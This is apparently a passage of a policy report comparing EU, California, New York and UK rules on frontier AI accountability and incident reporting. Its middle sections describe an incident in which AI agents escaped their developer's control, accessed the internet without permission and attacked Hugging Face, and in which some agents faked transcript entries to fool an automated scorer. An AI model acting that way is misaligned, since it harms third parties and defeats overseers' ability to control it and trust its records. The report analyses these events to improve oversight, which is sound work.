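The chapter sets out responsibilities at every level of a company. A board committee oversees systemic risk, and senior managers are responsible for particular risks. At least one other senior manager supports and monitors these managers' work, and should not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the whole process works. A signatory must also give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. These provisions are more specific than the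 single paragraph on internal governance in the Seoul commitments, and would separate the two jobs that Anthropic's 2025 policy gave to one officer.

Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must normally send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and how large a safety margin the company has allowed. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, whether outsiders influenced the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. The last item serves much the same purpose as the "reopen if" field in the invented risk register. Unlike Anthropic's risk reports, a Model Report goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary or nothing.

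A signatory's first report of a serious incident is due within a period that depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

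The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company that broke these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. No other instrument in the comparison gives an outside body such a clear power to do this. A company that has followed the code can more easily show that it complied with the rules, but the Commission can still investigate it.

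### Models that never leave the company

The EU's powers are less certain when a company uses a model only internally. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. One of its recitals (explanatory passages that guide how courts read a law) also suggests an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

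Suppose a developer never sells a model but uses it to write the code and training data for its next product. The developer could argue that this is research, and a regulator could reply that the model has become essential to the product it helps to build. The recital partly supports the regulator's argument, but it is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

The code reduces the problem for models that a company plans to put on the market, because signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. It does less for a powerful model that the company uses only internally, since a regulator may never learn enough about the model to show that the law applies.

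### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests whether its models reach them, decides whether its mitigations are adequate, and uses outside assessors. The company must also cover its internal governance and the danger that a model used internally could evade oversight. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part in them.

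The company also sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not specify how to assess this risk or what level is too high.

This restraint stems partly from the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. According to Lawfare, Newsom considered it a blanket restriction unsuited to the pace of the technology. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended more targeted measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how lawmakers narrowed the new bill further by dropping the attorney general's power to update its definitions. A state department now recommends changes,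 which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into accountability the state can enforce. The law partly succeeds. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked criticism, but California can now fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The state can also fine a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

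However, the company still writes the framework, and it can change a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The law makes it harder for a company to break such a promise quietly, but not much harder to withdraw it.

The state also has difficulty finding violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and says the law produces "disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, since developers must also publish results from their assessments and report some incidents. But if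 a company says it tests its filters together before every release, SB 53 gives outsiders no way to inspect the logs.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53. The original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

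New York's law differs from California's in a few ways that matter for accountability. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can make rules, so the state will have some staff whose job is to read the reports. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed set them at $10 million and $30 million.

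### Why California did not count the Hugging Face attack

California officials said that an attack on another company by 700 AI agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory incident reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The attack seems to be the kind of event that incident reporting is for. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

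SB 53 requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which has four definitions. Applied to the attack, they give the following results.

| Definition in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and this causes death or injury. | Nobody stole weights or suffered a physical injury. |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. | The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. |
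| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody suffered a physical injury. |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to produce such deception. | Arguable |

The last definition is the closest fit. Some agents faked entries in their own transcripts during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that the faked entries were small trials aimed at an automated scorer. It is debatable whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the officials' reading is reasonable. The main problem is the definitions. Three of them depend on how much harm occurred, even though an escape that harms nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that kills people.

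The EU's code fits the attack better because its list includes serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so a five-day limit would have required a first report by July 25. It is less clear how the duty applies to the unreleased research model behind most of the agents. The Commission could not yet impose fines, because its power to do so began on August 2.

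The public would not have learned sooner under either deadline, because OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. A duty to report would have mattered more in May, when staff saw agents using the internet without permission. But none of the deadlines applies to a warning sign like that unless it already counts as an incident.

Even when California receives a report, other developers with the same weakness in their own sandboxes may learn little from it or never hear of the incident. A report must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. State officials can share it with lawmakers and other agencies, but reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

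### Proposals for better incident reporting

GovAI recommends seven changes, and the Hugging Face case shows what most of them would do.

| Proposal | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the unauthorized internet access in May. |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | It would no longer matter that the agents were in a test or that one model was unreleased. |
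| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI could not have excluded its own safeguards and management decisions from the investigators' questions. |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face might have known on July 16 whose agents had attacked it. |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators would depend less on whatever the company happened to save. |
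| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to prefer "could" to "should". |
| Require a repair plan, check that the company carries it out, and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would check whether its new escalation rules work. |

A small regulator could easily receive more near-miss reports than it can handle, because a large developer may run millions of agents and many of them will do something odd every day. The regulator could reduce the number by requiring reports only for a few clear events, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or obtaining credentials it was not given. Companies need such a list for their own triggers anyway.

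Legal protection for candid reports is probably the most contentious proposal, because a company might use it to escape blame for recklessness. US aviation offers a partial model. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An AI version could protect the report while leaving the company liable to anyone it harmed.

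*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, deals with how to put laws like SB 53 into practice. It starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the claims. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) made a similar case when the law passed, calling its measures evidence-generating.

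Verification is still weak. The Carnegie report recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Its writers know the field well, but several have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. One now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

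Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and the AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' permission. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objected that this arrangement guarantees neither access to a model before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

The ten gaps the committee identifies include weak protection for whistleblowers, no legal right to inspect models, no independent checks on safety claims, no controls on internal use and no power to halt a deployment. It suggests closing them with several measures at once, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. The committee also insists that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept, whereas the White House accord and SB 53 leave those decisions to companies.

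### Promises or legal duties

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that nobody yet knows which rules work. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law that required a particular test in 2025 might have required one that models could recognize as a test by 2026. Companies can replace a bad test in a week, but California's legislature has to vote to change a definition. The White House accord also moved quickly, from signature to deadlines in about nine weeks.

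In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but accepts that it leaves other questions open. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Trump gives a more practical reason for this approach, that frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to come in and examine them. He also promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, even though the accord he signed includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

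Trump's point about complexity is a reason to pay for skilled inspectors. Three outsiders learned a lot about OpenAI's agents in six days, once they had access. The argument from uncertainty is stronger, but it applies only to some duties. Scientists may disagree about how to measure a model's ability to deceive, but a company doesn't need better science to record who accepted a risk, keep the logs of an incident, or tell a regulator that an agent has escaped. A law can require these things now and leave the choice of tests open, much as the EU's code does.

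Voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them, and only for as long as those companies choose to keep them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and Meta did not sign the EU's code. A company that pays for audits and accepts delays may lose customers to one that does neither. A legal duty reduces that disadvantage, which may be why some developers support modest laws.

Existing law offers people a remedy after harm occurs. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs allege that the company broke a California law on computer access and that the agents' autonomy is no defense. If they win, other developers will have a reason to contain their agents better. But a lawsuit takes years, and a judge can award damages without deciding who should have stopped the test.

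A duty will not change much either if breaking it is cheap. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $10 billion could save $20 million by skipping a step that the law requires, and that it has a 10% chance of being caught. The largest expected fine for one violation is:

California: 10% × $1 million = $100,000

EU: 10% × 3% × $10 billion = $30 million

Only the EU's fine outweighs the saving. California's would fall short even if the company were certain to be caught. The comparison uses maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose, and leaves out lawsuits and lost trust, which may worry a company more than a $1 million fine. Still, it suggests that better verification would not make SB 53 a strong deterrent without larger fines or a power to delay a release. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general shows that a state can secure such a power inside a company, although the state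 had unusual leverage because a charity controlled the business.

Legislators can reasonably require the parts of accountability that are already well understood: a named owner for each serious risk, an independent committee with power to refuse a release, preserved records, prompt reports of escapes, and access for qualified outsiders. For now, they can let companies choose their own tests and methods of estimation, provided the companies disclose them. It is harder to let companies decide how much risk the public must bear, because the people who would be harmed had no part in the decision. Legislators may not yet be able to set a numerical limit, but they can require each company to state its own and give a regulator the authority to reject it.
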